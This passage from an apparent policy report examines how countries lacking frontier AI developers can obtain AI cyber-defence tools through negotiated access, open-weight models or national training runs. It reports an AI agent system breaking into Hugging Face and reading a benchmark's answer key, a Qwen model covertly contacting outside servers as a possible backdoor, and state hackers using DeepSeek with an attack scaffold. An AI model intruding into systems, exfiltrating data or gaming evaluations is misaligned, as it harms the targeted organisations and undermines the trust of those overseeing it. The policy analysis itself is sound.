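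They barely protect a single important target, because the follower in the example could make 2,000 attempts a day and an attack on one ministry might need only ten.

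## Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a large supply of advanced chips. Their governments can negotiate access to a restricted model, adapt an open-weight model, or train their own.

| Route | Main costs | Who can cut it off | Likely capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | Usage fees, and meeting the developer's security conditions | The developer or its government | Close to the frontier, but mainly for defence |
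| Open-weight model | Chips to run it and staff to adapt it | Nobody, once a country has the weights; developers can withhold later models | Some months behind the frontier, and weaker at attacking networks |
| Own model | Thousands of chips for months, plus researchers and data | Chip suppliers and their governments | Probably below the best open-weight models |

### Negotiated access

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, most of them American. *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* reports that many foreign banks, regulators and governments then asked for access or briefings. In early June, Anthropic said it would give access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that these countries included India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and several EU members.

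The European Union gained most clearly, because its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was one of the new members. South Korea's known recipients, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, are all companies. India and Japan are on the list of countries, but Goel's list of recipients includes no organisation from either. The news that India had gained access therefore means only that at least one organisation there had, which may not be part of the government.

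Anthropic also chose the members. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI* quotes its condition that each organisation first meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on an organisation in a country of five million would rarely affect nearly that many. Such a country still benefits when Samsung or the payments network Swift repairs its software, but nobody will have searched the software that runs the country's tax office for flaws.

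About ten days after the expansion, the United States ordered the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so foreign members may have kept access to that model. But Americans were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reports that more than 100 "trusted partners" regained it on 26 June. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure.

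A second American supplier would not have removed this risk. LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners and gave their details to the authorities.

Access to one model also loses value as newer ones appear. About ten weeks after the June expansion, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, and anyone could soon download it. On 30 November, Anthropic offered a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to American public agencies through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A foreign government negotiating access should therefore also ask for later versions and for notice before anyone withdraws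 them.

### What open weights already provide

#### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models through commercial services. The records were full of live attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable, and the attackers as OpenAI's models, which then read the answer key to ExploitGym.

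Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Agents using the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data, which included passwords and other credentials, stayed on its systems.

This case is good evidence that an open-weight model can do valuable defensive work when hosted models are unavailable. It does not show that GLM-5.2 was better at the work, because there are no results from the closed models to compare. Reading records of an attack is also a different task from finding new flaws. A ministry investigating a breach would still have the same problem as Hugging Face, and even stronger reasons not to send its records abroad. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model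 they can run themselves before they need it.

Most governments can afford to run one copy of GLM-5.2. Compressed to half a byte each, its 753 billion parameters take up about 377 gigabytes and fit on five 80-gigabyte chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so a server with eight such chips is a more realistic minimum.

#### The attacks with DeepSeek

Attackers use the same kind of model. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes findings by the American security company CrowdStrike about a group it calls VAPOR PANDA. From 17 October, the group used DeepSeek with ARTEX, a scaffold for attacking networks, against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and defence companies. CrowdStrike saw attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days.

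Most of these attacks may have achieved little. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine organisations, fewer than one in twenty of the targets, although it may have missed others. The campaign shows how many targets a small team can attack with such tools, but not what DeepSeek can do alone, because a human operator directed the work and the group also used a second model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

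ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion. That would have cost about $17 at the rate AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 per 100 million tokens, though the group may have used a different version. It is also unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for a hosted service, which the provider could have cut off.

NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. AI may not explain the whole increase. The firm says hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly capable, cheap to run and weakly safeguarded. By August, TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using the stronger Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for the hackers.

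These experienced hackers used a modest model to do more of what they already knew how to do. A country could get a similar benefit from a cheap open-weight model if it had skilled security staff to direct the agents and judge their results. Without such staff, it would benefit much less.

#### Whether a downloaded model can be trusted

A government may also worry about what a foreign developer has put into the weights. Colville reports that researchers at Cohere Labs ran a small Qwen model in an isolated environment and found that in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks it tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in Beijing. The model also tried to download files from an Alibaba server in Singapore without being asked.

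Other companies reproduced the behaviour and thought it was more likely an accident of training than a deliberate backdoor, though they could not rule out a backdoor. One of them, Zenity Labs, looked for the kind of trigger that usually activates a backdoor and found no clear one. A government can contain this problem by running the model on machines with no outside connection. Hidden flaws in the model's judgement would be harder to detect, so the government still needs to test the model on known problems.

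### How China could narrow the open route

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese developers, which makes countries that rely on them dependent on decisions in China. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the terms, of which these matter most here:

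| Technology or activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery that meets set benchmarks | Licence |
| Weights, source code and design of the largest or highest-ranked models | Licence |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Exempt |
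| Foreign use of a restricted model through a hosted service or app | Not covered |

A model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the world's top ten on certain measures. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had reached 2 trillion parameters by October. The effect of the ranking criterion is the hardest to predict, because the draft names no ranking body. A high place in one narrow ranking might be enough, so a smaller model such as GLM-5.3 could need a licence.

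#### What the draft would change

The draft restricts open models less than the phrase "export ban" suggests. In a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, approved almost as soon as a company applies. These licences cover technology that needs a licence, not anything in the banned category.

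A general model can both find flaws and write malicious code, so whether a developer may release it could depend on how it is classified. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggests in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that regulators may consider whether a system is mainly intended for sensitive targets. That approach would favour general models over specialised attack tools such as ARTEX.

The registration requirement is the only part of the announcement already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they export any listed technology, and licensing a model's weights for use abroad counts as an export. The consultation on the bans and licence requirements ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as proposals on 3 December.

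Registration has not stopped open releases so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state media report of 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed releases. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later. ChinaTalk says the draft rules may encourage developers to publish large models early, because the final rules would not cover weights already public.

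The bigger change may be that Beijing could choose who benefits. The ministry promises to make exports easier for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a Chinese conference in November, ministers from 20 countries, including Kazakhstan, South Africa, Iran and Zambia, agreed to cooperate more closely on open-source technology. Such countries could find themselves negotiating for access to Chinese models too, on terms set by Beijing.

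#### What developers are already holding back

Some developers have restricted their models before the rules require it. Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen without its weights, so users can't download or adapt the full version. Tencent reduced the offensive functions of Hy4 before releasing it, and a DeepSeek researcher said in November that his company was considering limits on some capabilities. Ding and Anderson connect the recent restraint to the government's proposal. Safety concerns probably also contributed, since Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be capable of real harm. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold the weights, because customers then have to pay for its service.

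Alibaba's decision is the more serious one for a country that depends on open weights. Engineers with enough chips and expertise can give a downloaded model further security training and recover some of what the developer removed, but they can't do this without the weights.

#### How quickly old weights age

If developers stopped publishing new weights, countries would keep the models they had, but those models would fall behind. A model that is four months behind now would be 16 months behind after a year. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, it could handle tasks only 2^(−16/4.7), or about 9 per cent, as long as the leader's. After two years the figure would be below 2 per cent.

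This assumes that the trend continues and that nobody improves the old model. Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 shows that further training can add a lot of skill to an existing base model, so a capable team could slow the decline. An ageing model is also a bigger problem for defenders, whose opponents may have newer models, than for attackers with poorly protected targets.

### Training a national model

A country that wants to avoid this dependence could train its own model from scratch. A run on the scale of the largest Chinese ones, at 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, would take about 14 million chip-hours, assuming each advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. That is about 6,400 chips working for three months. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $28 million.

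Many governments could afford that sum, but it covers only one successful run. A country would also have to pay for experiments, failed runs, data, post-training and researchers with the expertise to do the work. It might also be unable to rent or buy that many chips. With 500 of them, the same run would take more than three years, and the frontier would have moved a long way by then.

The result would still probably be weaker than the models others release for free. Chinese developers trained at about this scale with years of experience, and their models remain behind American ones in network attacks. With a national model, a government would know exactly what the model was trained on, and no foreign developer could withdraw it. But the country would still depend on foreign suppliers if the chips came from abroad. Since November, for example, exporters have needed an American licence to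 send advanced chips to Indonesia or Brazil.

An open-weight model is a much better use of chips for a country that has 500 of them. At eight chips per copy, the country could run about 60 copies of GLM-5.2 at once, or set some chips aside to train the model on its own security records. If the country also has access to a restricted model, it can use that model to search its most important software for vulnerabilities while the access lasts, and keep the open model for secret data and emergencies.
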